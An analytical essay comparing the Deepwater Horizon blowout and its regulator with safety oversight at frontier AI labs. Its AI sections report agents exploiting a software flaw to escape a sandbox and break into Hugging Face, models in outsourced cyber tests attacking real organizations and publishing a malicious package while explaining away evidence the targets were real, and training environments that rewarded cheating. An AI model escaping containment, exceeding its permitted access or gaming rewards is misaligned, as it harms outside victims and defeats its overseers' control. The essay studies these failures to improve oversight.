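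OpenAI said all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

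The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked.

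In a joint letter on October 8, the three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the case to limit METR's access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because most of the evidence is statements from people with a stake in the answer. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and a lab has to protect secrets that could help an attacker. But OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" the former employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. Even if every dismissal was justified, staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to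 say less to outsiders.

Fear that keeps warnings from managers is a different danger from the ones in the Macondo record. The Chief Counsel's team mostly described people who kept their concerns to themselves or got no useful answer when they raised them. There is no proof that fear now keeps warnings from OpenAI's managers, and it would be hard to prove because frightened people rarely say that they are afraid.

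Some staff have taken their warnings outside their labs. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the decision and that the resignation caught lawmakers' attention. A public resignation can reach people an internal memo would not, but it removes a worried employee from the place where decisions are made. A single resignation is also little evidence of how a lab treats the concerns of those who stay.

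### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier labs to retaliate against employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken the Act or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

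If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That would help someone who suspects that the lab's stated reason is a pretext. But METR is a private nonprofit and is not among the recipients listed in the Act, so an employee who took a concern there might not be protected. Some early warnings would also fall short of the Act's standard. In late May, an agent using a message board probably would not have looked like a threat to 50 lives. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws, but a worrying test result may not break any law.

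In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. They can report to their employer or the authorities, and they can go public if nobody takes appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. An employer that punishes them must prove that it had another justification. These rights protect someone who wants to talk to a journalist better than California's do, but they cover only reports of legal violations. They may also be of little use to the many lab employees who work in the United States or Britain.

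None of these laws requires a lab to stop work when it receives a warning. Legal protection would probably have made little difference to OpenAI's response in May and June, because nothing published so far suggests that staff who saw the signs stayed quiet out of fear. California requires large labs to offer an anonymous way to report concerns, and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the first signs, so a quarterly report could have reached the directors too late.

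## What happens when safety work is split among many firms?

Oil companies once owned their rigs and employed the crews. Costs and increasingly specialized technology pushed them toward contractors. Only seven of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon worked for BP. The Chief Counsel's team did not object to the use of contractors, because nobody can drill a deepwater well without specialists. But it found three faults in how the companies worked together. BP did not check its contractors' work properly, the contractors deferred to BP, and nobody had settled who was competent to interpret the negative pressure test.

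### The cement job

Halliburton was responsible for recommending a cement recipe, testing it and pumping it into the well, while BP had to decide whether the recipe was suitable. According to the 2014 ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, their contract required BP to treat Halliburton's recommendations as "opinions only", with no warranty. BP's internal guidance was stricter: "Reliance on service company expertise is unacceptable."

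After the blowout, BP said it had relied on Halliburton to point out problems with the cement, though it had good reasons not to. A 2007 audit prepared for BP had found that Halliburton's laboratory staff ran tests well but had little experience evaluating the results. BP's engineers had also known for years about problems with Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer on the job, and BP had already asked Halliburton to reassign him. A few days before the blowout, BP engineer Brian Morel complained that he had asked for the laboratory tests several times and that Gagliano had "waited until the last minute".

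BP did not supervise Gagliano more closely while it waited for a replacement. Its engineers admitted they had not reviewed his work "line by line", and they did not review the failed February foam test. According to the court, BP's cementing specialist, Erick Cunningham, looked at Halliburton's recommendation. But as far as the Chief Counsel's team could tell, nobody had shown him the stability tests.

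Both companies also went ahead despite a risk they knew about. The cement was left over from another well and contained an additive that breaks up bubbles, which made it risky to foam. In December 2009 Gagliano told two BP engineers that leftover cement on the Marianas, the first rig at Macondo, could not be foamed for that reason. He later recommended foaming the leftover cement on the Deepwater Horizon, with another chemical to counteract the additive, and BP agreed. Judge Barbier found that BP had a financial reason to use the cement because it had already paid for it. Halliburton had no financial reason to use it and could have sold BP a new batch.

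Halliburton raised only two concerns about the cement job. Gagliano mentioned that using few centralizers could leave channels in the cement, but said he "did not think there would be a well control issue". A technician on the rig briefly suggested pumping more mud through the well first. Halliburton did not object to the small volume of cement or the slow pumping, and it did not suggest a cement log. Gagliano later said that recommending a log was not Halliburton's role and that he "was never asked".

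Halliburton has argued that its job was to do what the operator told it. But an operator needs the relevant information to make good decisions, and Halliburton had passed on only some of its stability results.

Speaking up did not always help, either. M-I, the drilling fluids contractor, suggested using the leftover crack-plugging fluid as spacer but warned BP that it might clog narrow passages, and BP used it anyway.

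### Who could read the pressure test?

BP designed the negative pressure test, supervised it and had the final say on the result. Transocean's crew carried it out and had the authority to stop work if they disagreed. Both companies were supposed to be satisfied before the work continued, but each could rely on the other's judgment.

BP's John Guide insisted to the Chief Counsel's team that Transocean's crew could recognize a failed test. Transocean later argued that its driller and drilling supervisor were "tradesmen" who were not competent to interpret one. The team found this hard to believe, because drill crews are supposed to be experts at recognizing a kick. Neither company had given its staff formal training in the test.

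BP's own supervision was weaker than usual that day. Bob Kaluza, one of the two well site leaders, was filling in for a colleague who had gone ashore for a well control course. Kaluza had never been a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon and did not know the well's history. BP's guidelines required several managers to sign off when a project lost someone with specific knowledge of it, but BP skipped this step.

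The Chief Counsel's team thought the well site leaders had accepted the "bladder effect" in deference to Transocean's more experienced crew. Barbier inferred that the theory had more likely come from Kaluza than from Jason Anderson, the Transocean supervisor. A BP trainee testified that Kaluza, when asked, had told him such an effect was possible, and Kaluza wrote a detailed explanation of it five days after the blowout. If Barbier was right, deference to the contractor explains less of the mistake than the Chief Counsel's team believed. Barbier held BP more responsible in either case, because its well site leaders had the final say and could have asked the engineers onshore.

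### How the court divided the fault

| Company | Share of fault | Degree | Main failings that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | Reckless | Misreading the pressure test, along with seven other negligent acts, such as skipping the cement log |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent | Misreading the test, responding badly to the kick, delaying the rig's disconnection and maintaining the blowout preventer poorly |
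| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent | Missing a sign of the kick while monitoring the well |

Barbier weighed each company's errors by how serious they were and how much they had contributed to the disaster, rather than simply counting them. BP contributed to most of Transocean's failures. For example, by accepting the pressure test, BP probably led the crew to think the well was secure. The crew also had only minutes to respond to the kick, while BP had made its mistakes over a longer period, with time to consider its choices.

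Halliburton's 3 percent share of the fault was entirely for Sperry's monitoring of the well. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", including its destruction of computer simulations after the blowout. But he assigned no fault for it because he concluded that the cement went to the wrong place and would not have sealed the well even if it had been stable. The Chief Counsel's team considered unstable foam a possible cause, and on that view Halliburton's share might have been much larger. The percentages therefore depend on a disputed account of the well's failure and are a poor guide to how well each company did its job. In November 2014 the court refused BP's request to change the findings or hold a new trial, according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015).

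### Who does what in AI

Frontier labs also depend on other companies, each of which may have information that the lab lacks.

| Outside company | What it does | What it may know that the lab does not |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Provides examples, ratings and practice tasks for training | Who did the work and how carefully anyone checked it |
| Software supplier | Provides programs that the lab's own systems rely on | Flaws that it or its other customers have found |
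| Cloud host | Runs data centers that the lab rents | Faults in the equipment and unusual traffic |
| Test firm | Builds or runs tests of a model | How it set up the test and what the test leaves out |
| Deploying company | Builds the model into its own products | How customers use it and what goes wrong |

The law places most of the duties on the lab. Under the EU's AI Act, a lab must publish a summary of the content used to train its model and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. California's frontier AI law requires large labs to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but gives the evaluators no duties. The AI Act also provides for written agreements between suppliers and the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has no matching requirement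 for a frontier lab's suppliers.

Contracts may also restrict what an outside company can reveal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

Cloud hosts usually take responsibility for their own systems and leave customers responsible for what they run there. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why it can be hard to divide responsibility this way. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could download software through a program called Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. JFrog had written the program, but OpenAI was running its own copy, according to OpenAI's technical report.

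In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach proposes making each company responsible for what it controls. The company running a test would be responsible for the model, its tools and the test environment, and its suppliers would be responsible for the security of their own services. Under that rule, JFrog had to fix the flaw in its program, but OpenAI was responsible for having no second barrier in case the program had a flaw.

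VentureBeat counted four incidents in 50 days involving the software supply chains of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It found that neither outside tests nor system cards, the reports that labs publish about a model's abilities and risks, covered the systems that had failed. In one attack, on May 11, 2026, a self-spreading program published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages in six minutes. The packages carried valid proof of origin because the attacker had hijacked the supplier's release system, so a lab that checked only the origin of its software would have accepted them.

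### A supplier's mistake in a safety test

The company Irregular builds test environments for several frontier labs, including some in which a model has to break into simulated computers and find hidden information. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had reached the internet and attacked real organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and neither company had noticed.

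Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

Models from OpenAI and Meta had also attacked outside organizations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Sharing a supplier exposed three rivals to the same mistake, though it may also have helped the warning spread. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026).

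The failures were rare enough to escape routine checks. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If it had checked a random 1 percent, for example, its chance of including even one of the six would have been:

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its July search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute noticed sooner when models misbehaved in one of its own tests that July. It had deliberately given them internet access, but its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the problem within about an hour.

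Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to "human oversight" and notes that the company usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. These deadlines leave little time for a lab and its supplier to compare assumptions, though Irregular did not blame the deadlines for its mistakes. The company now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer.

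Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, complained that Irregular had given three different explanations for the matching name. Irregular said that its check had failed, that the real website was obscure, and that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Its plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the third.

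The closest parallel at Macondo is the confusion over the pressure test, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure the test environment was sealed. There is no evidence that Irregular had doubts and kept quiet, as Halliburton's staff did, or that the labs distrusted Irregular, as BP distrusted Gagliano.

Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and explained away evidence that their targets were real. Researchers replayed parts of the run in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

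Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it has asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, verify the block before every test, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asked them to monitor each run in real time and tell the model what it may attack.

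### Who would answer for the harm?

Outsiders cannot tell who would have to compensate the organizations the models attacked, because that may depend on the contracts between Irregular and the labs. The Record reported that none of the companies had said whether they had notified regulators or whether any victims were considering legal action.

A lab probably could not defend itself by pointing out that its rivals had used the same supplier. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found the owners of a tugboat at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes little effort.

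Kierans and colleagues recommend going further by borrowing a principle from nuclear power, where a plant's operator is liable for harm that third parties cause if it failed to take adequate security measures. They argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm from their systems, even when someone else misuses them. This would give labs a strong reason to check on suppliers and on companies that deploy their models. It could also make suppliers less careful, unless labs' contracts allowed them to recover damages from those suppliers.

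The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026, and allows claims against the makers of defective components as well as the maker of the finished product. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company hacked by an AI model.

### Product teams and safety teams

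Frontier labs do more of their critical work themselves than BP did, which is an important limit on the comparison with BP's contractors. BP hired one company to drill its well and another to cement it, while a lab designs and trains its own models and runs many of the tests. A closer parallel may be the division between product teams and safety teams inside a lab.

Anthropic described a problem of this kind in its August account. By the spring of 2026, its staff were producing practice environments for reinforcement learning faster than the company could check them. Some rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but human reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents in Irregular's tests, although its September analysis did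 not find a single root cause.

In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. The teams that built the flagged environments had to fix them, and each one had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. Separately, to improve security, the company reassigned about 150 product engineers and paused work on most new product features.

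A lab's managers can order changes like these across the whole company, whereas BP could only ask Halliburton to replace Gagliano. But the same managers may be responsible for releasing the product on time, and safety staff who work for them have no separate company to support them if they object. Having a single employer also doesn't ensure that information reaches the right people. BP's own engineers and well site leaders communicated poorly with each other.

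## What was wrong with the drilling regulator, and did the reforms fix it?

The US drilling regulator, MMS, had conflicting duties, like a lab whose managers are responsible for both products and safety. The National Commission found that MMS had a financial reason to promote drilling, too little expertise to question what companies told it, and rules that had fallen behind deepwater technology. Some MMS employees also had improper ties to the industry, though the Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

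### Raising revenue from drilling

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 because the government was losing royalties, the payments that companies owe for oil and gas from public land. A federal panel had accused the US Geological Survey, which collected them, of missing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulatory agencies at George Washington University, tells this history in *Reform in Real Time*. The new agency took over royalties, offshore leasing and offshore safety. Few people objected to the combination, because splitting the offshore work between two agencies had caused delays and turf wars.

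By 2009 offshore royalties brought in nearly $12 billion a year, according to a report by House Oversight Committee Republicans (2009). The National Commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Leasing more seabed raised more money, while strict reviews slowed drilling. Bob Graham, the Commission's co-chairman, said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

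This incentive is hard to trace to any decision about Macondo, because it would mostly have influenced budgets, hiring and which rules the agency chose to write, long before BP applied for a permit.

### One engineer, several hundred permits

MMS had about 600 people in its Gulf operations, but only about a fifth of them worked in the five district offices that dealt with individual wells. The New Orleans district had one drilling engineer to review 25 to 30 percent of all permit applications for the Gulf, or several hundred a year. At 300 a year, the engineer would have had to finish more than one every working day. BP submitted more than ten applications for the Macondo well alone.

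MMS missed even simple errors. On April 14 and 15, BP filed three applications for its last string of casing. All three listed 150 cubic feet of cement, or about 26 barrels, when BP planned to pump about 60. The first also contradicted itself about the width of the casing, and the second's written description omitted a section of pipe that was already in the well. MMS approved all three. The errors did no harm, but they suggest that nobody was reading the applications closely.

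MMS required companies to submit predictions of the pressures deep in the rock, but its staff did not review them. Staff could not recall the agency ever rejecting an application because its predictions looked doubtful. In several cases they noticed risks in the Macondo design but said nothing, because they saw their job as checking compliance with the rules. One feared he might be held responsible if he recommended a design that then caused problems.

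Inspections of the rig had a similar weakness. MMS required companies to take a blowout preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years, but parts of the one on the Deepwater Horizon had gone almost ten years without recertification. MMS inspectors did not mention this when they inspected the rig on April 1, 2010, possibly because the requirement was missing from their checklist.

### What the rules left out

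Most of MMS's rules were the same for a well in 5,000 feet of water as for one in shallow water. They contained little about the risks the Chief Counsel's team later identified.

| Risk at Macondo | What MMS required in April 2010 |
|---|---|
| Too few centralizers | Nothing |
| Unstable foamed cement | Nothing. BP did not have to report any tests or even tell MMS that it was using foam |
| Too little cement | At least 500 feet of cement above the highest oil or gas, but BP's applications did not show where that was |
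| Cement that failed to seal | A check only if there were signs of a bad job. A pressure test that did not examine the cement was enough |
| A leak into the well before temporary abandonment | No negative pressure test |
| Only one barrier in the well while the crew removed the mud | Nothing |
| A very deep cement plug | The top of the plug within 1,000 feet of the seafloor, unless MMS approved an alternative |

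The Chief Counsel's team considered the lack of a requirement to run a negative pressure test the most notable gap in the regulations. Everyone it consulted agreed that a well like Macondo needed the test. But BP had told MMS that it would run one, and it did, so merely requiring the test would have changed nothing. The men on the rig needed a clear procedure and a standard for judging the result. After the blowout, the government began requiring companies to submit both in advance and to record the results. Under that rule, BP's engineers would have had to decide what counted as a failed test before anyone was under pressure to explain one away.

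### Two requests from BP

On April 16 BP asked MMS for permission to set its next cement plug 3,000 feet below the seafloor, three times as deep as the rules allowed. The request included a short list of steps and a 40-word explanation. BP said that the deep plug would reduce the risk of damage to the area that the lockdown sleeve had to seal, that the abandonment was only temporary, and that it would make the plug longer to compensate for the depth. MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

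MMS's own rules allowed an alternative only if it was at least as safe as the normal requirement. The official who approved the plug told the Chief Counsel's team that BP had told him the sleeve required it. He thought installing the sleeve early was a good idea, but admitted he had no training or expertise in such work. BP had installed sleeves at two other Gulf wells with much shallower plugs, so a better-informed reviewer could have asked why Macondo needed a deeper one.

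MMS also did not ask what would hold back the oil and gas once the crew removed the mud, or whether the crew could set the plug first. Its rules covered the plug's depth but not the order of the steps.

MMS did sometimes refuse BP's requests. On March 10 it rejected a request to postpone a scheduled test of the blowout preventer, even though BP had a plausible safety reason for the delay. The well had lost drilling mud into cracks in the rock in February, and BP wanted the crew to line the hole with casing before the repair to those cracks gave way.

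Familiarity may explain the difference. MMS staff dealt with blowout preventer tests all the time, while the official who approved the deep plug had to rely on BP's account of the sleeve. But MMS had let BP follow industry practice and test parts of the same preventer at lower pressures than the rules normally required. A single refusal shows that MMS staff could say no, but not that they did so often enough.

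### Is "capture" the right word?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In *Captured by Disaster*, Carrigan (2014) wrote that MMS looked at first like perhaps the clearest case in recent history. But he thought people had rushed to explain why the industry had captured MMS without asking to what extent it had done so, or how much capture had to do with the spill.

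The regulator's Royalty in Kind program accepted oil and gas from companies in place of cash royalties. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nine of the program's roughly 50 employees had taken gifts from the industry, including trips and invitations to parties, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, also supplied the wording of a safety rule that MMS finalized two weeks after the blowout, according to an investigation quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*. The rule covered controlling pressure in deepwater wells. The institute had done the same for dozens of earlier rules. The agency received two public comments on the new rule, both favorable, from an industry committee and BP.

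Carrigan's main objection was that the royalty scandal had happened in a different office from the one overseeing offshore drilling. MMS handled revenue collection in Colorado and ran its offshore work mostly from the Gulf, and the two sides had so little contact that they struggled to share production data, according to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument. Carrigan thought that, if anything, regulation had interfered with revenue collection.

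Before the blowout, critics complained that MMS collected too little money. The House Republicans' report, published six months earlier, said it had lost billions in royalties over a decade. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, testified after the spill that her organization had published five reports on MMS since 1995, mostly about lost royalties. An agency that let companies underpay and also failed to police their drilling fits the capture theory better than the theory that it sacrificed safety for revenue. However, the National Commission was concerned that MMS had a reason to promote drilling, which it could do even while collecting royalties badly.

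Carrigan put more of the blame on politicians and voters. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, giving up revenue to get more drilling. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years, the only hearing on regulation was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion had shifted too. In 1990 Americans who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one, but by early 2010 those who preferred growth were 15 percentage points ahead. Less than three weeks before the blowout, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

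This is good evidence that MMS would have been under pressure to approve drilling even if it had collected no revenue. It is less convincing as a defense of the agency's structure, because the staff who leased the seabed and the staff who policed safety worked in the same unit, which MMS had designed to bring their work together. Carrigan noted that nobody had regarded this as a problem before the spill, but by his own count Congress had barely looked into it.

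His wider research also gives the Commission some support. He found that federal agencies that have other duties besides regulation perform worse on average, though he thought this might partly reflect the difficulty of coordinating several kinds of work. In a review of his book *Structured to Fail* (2017), the Cato Institute stressed his conclusion that unclear goals alone had not caused the failure.

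Regulatory capture fits the rules that the industry wrote for itself, but not the March 10 refusal. Nor is it needed to explain why one overworked engineer approved a plug he did not understand. Graham's description of the regulators as "consistently outmatched" fits more of the evidence. This matters for reform, because moving an outmatched safety office into a separate agency does not make its staff more expert.

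### What changed after the blowout

In May 2010 Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, ordered the breakup of MMS. By late 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the money. The Obama administration also asked Congress for $91 million in extra resources, including $25 million from higher inspection fees. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety much earlier.

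The National Commission wanted to go further. Its recommendations, collected in the National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023), included an independent safety agency within the Interior Department and regular funding from the industry. It also urged Congress to write the reforms into law so that a later administration could not easily undo them. Fran Ulmer, one of the commissioners, said in Richards (2020), *‘We are much less safe.’ 4 lessons from Deepwater Horizon*, that Congress never did.

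Carrigan concluded that the breakup had done little to change how the staff worked together. Walter Cruickshank, who spent more than 40 years with the offshore regulators, described one important benefit in Northey and Stevenson (2026), *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. With a separate safety bureau, a safety official automatically attended the department's regular meetings with its political leaders. Before the split, safety had mostly come up after an accident. Both men may be right, since the engineers could have gone on working much as before while their bosses heard about safety more often.

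The new safety rules changed more of what companies had to do. In October 2010 the government tightened the requirements for well design and blowout preventers and brought in outside engineers to check them. It also required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system, a written plan for finding and controlling hazards. MMS had worked on this idea with the industry since the early 1990s but had left it voluntary. In 2013 BSEE added rules that let any worker stop dangerous work and required companies to define who was in charge at each stage and to have accredited outsiders audit their systems.

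These requirements address problems at Macondo, where even senior staff disagreed about who was accountable for safety. But BP already had a safety management program and told its employees to stop dangerous work. The independent audits were the larger change, because they gave someone outside the company a reason to check whether people followed the plan.

### The well control rule

In 2016 BSEE issued the well control rule, the most detailed of the post-Macondo regulations. It covered well design, casing, cementing and blowout preventers, and required companies to monitor some operations in real time. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, later wrote that the rule might well have prevented the blowout had it been in force in 2010.

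The rule has changed with almost every administration since, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. The first Trump administration loosened it in 2019, after reports that BSEE had already granted 1,700 waivers. The Biden administration tightened parts of it in 2023. BSEE's agenda (2025) cited a Trump administration order that called for the 2023 version to be suspended, revised or rescinded.

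BSEE followed in February 2026 with a proposal milder than that order, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of the independent experts who certify their equipment unless it asked for them.

Some of these disputes are about engineering as much as politics. The 2016 rule required companies to test blowout preventers every two weeks. The 2019 revision let them wait three weeks if they met certain conditions, because the industry had found that frequent testing wears out the equipment. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, an offshore trade group, said it was inaccurate to call such changes a rollback. He may be right about the tests, but reducing scrutiny of the independent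 experts is harder to defend on engineering grounds, because a regulator short of its own engineers depends heavily on those experts.

### Back to one agency

On July 10, 2026, the Trump administration merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, undoing their separation. Revenue collection stayed separate. The merger needed only an order from the Interior Secretary because Congress had never put the separation into law.

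In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department argued that two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems, and that one bureau could follow a project from lease to cleanup. It also said that reviews had traced the disaster primarily to failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". Placing primary blame on the companies is fair, but dismissing the MMS's organizational deficiencies leaves out the National Commission's conclusion that combining leasing and safety had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals", as Northey and Stevenson quoted it. Donald Boesch, a former commissioner, called the merger "worrisome" for the same reason, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*.

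Cruickshank thought safety could remain prominent in a merged agency if the agency's leaders wanted it to. The order instructs the new bureau's director to establish clear lines of authority for safety enforcement and to report on improvements to inspections within a year. But it also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Six days after the order was signed, the department took a step toward its first sale of leases for seabed mining, Schuler (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In August it proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, Schuler reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The changes would affect requirements for relief rigs and blowout containment equipment, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Department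 of the Interior Proposes Updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*.

The bureau is also losing staff. The figures below come from the Marine Minerals Administration's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which combines the two old bureaus' figures for the earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Total budget | Lease rents paid into the main account |
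|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,304 | $432 million | $69 million |
| 2026 | 1,096 | $403 million | $80 million |
| 2027 (requested) | 874 | $296 million | $88 million |

The request would cut the staff by a third in two years. Part of the saving comes from ending work on offshore wind, which cost $20 million in 2026. But spending on environmental programs and enforcement would also fall by a third from its 2026 level, and the budget line that covers both oil leasing and safety inspections would shrink by about a fifth. Cruickshank noted that the bureau could move wind staff to oil and gas, and that more lease sales would create little extra work unless companies buy the leases and drill.

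Rents from leaseholders would cover about 31 percent of the bureau's main account in 2027, up from about 16 percent in 2025. Congress sets the total, so staff cannot raise their budget simply by leasing more seabed. But the safety regulator would depend more on money from leasing, which is awkward because its predecessor had a similar conflict of interest.

In late 2025 the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". After the comment made news, the administration put him on leave. The reasons may be in dispute, but other staff have seen that they could be put on leave after giving a public warning.

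The bureau's leadership has had close ties to the industry. Matthew Giacona, its first acting director, had worked for Milito's trade association, according to E&E News' *House Dems request ethics probe of acting BOEM director*. In October 2025, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2025) asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether he had worked on matters he used to lobby about. This was only an allegation, and Cruickshank said Giacona had a very good reputation among BOEM's staff. In August 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for oilfield services firm Halliburton* reported that he was about to join Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

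### Is offshore drilling safer?

Ten years after the blowout, people who knew the industry well disagreed about whether the country was safer. Terry Garcia, one of the seven commissioners, had helped write the recommendations that the government was weakening. He said the country was no safer and arguably "much less safe". Milito, who represented the companies that wanted the recommendations weakened, said it was "in a much better place today than we've ever been".

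The absence of another Macondo does not settle the argument. From 1975 to 2009, offshore operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in total, according to Carrigan. Then a single well spilled about 40 times as much in three months. Suppose that a disaster of this size happens on average once every 35 years. The chance of going 16 years without one would be:

e^(−16/35) ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

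If the reforms had cut the risk in half, the chance of sixteen quiet years would be about 80 percent, only slightly higher than if they had done nothing.

The Interior Department points to its inspections, which now number more than 12,000 a year. That number measures effort, and the inspection of April 1, 2010, shows how little a visit can reveal. Kicks and other near misses happen much more often than disasters, so records of them would be more useful. This is one reason the National Commission recommended reporting near misses in more detail.

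The industry is better prepared to contain a spill. Oil companies have set up two organizations that keep equipment ready to cap a runaway well. Such equipment could greatly reduce the damage from another blowout, but it would not have saved the 11 men on the rig. It may also be less useful in a different kind of accident. Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, thought another Macondo was far less likely than a repeat of the 2004 Taylor Energy spill, in which an undersea mudslide toppled a platform and broke several wells at once.

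### Five tests for an overseer

The Chief Counsel's team warned that putting more inspectors on the Deepwater Horizon would not have prevented the blowout. The companies made the dangerous decisions, and a better regulator might have missed them too. But the findings about MMS show why it was so unlikely to catch those decisions, and they suggest five questions to ask about any body that oversees dangerous work, whether a government agency or a private auditor.

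One test of an overseer is whether it gains from the activity it oversees. This test is based on the National Commission's finding that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling. Carrigan's evidence is a reason to apply the test broadly, because an agency that collects no revenue can still depend on politicians who want more drilling. Other relevant questions are who sets the agency's budget, who appoints its leaders and where those leaders work next.

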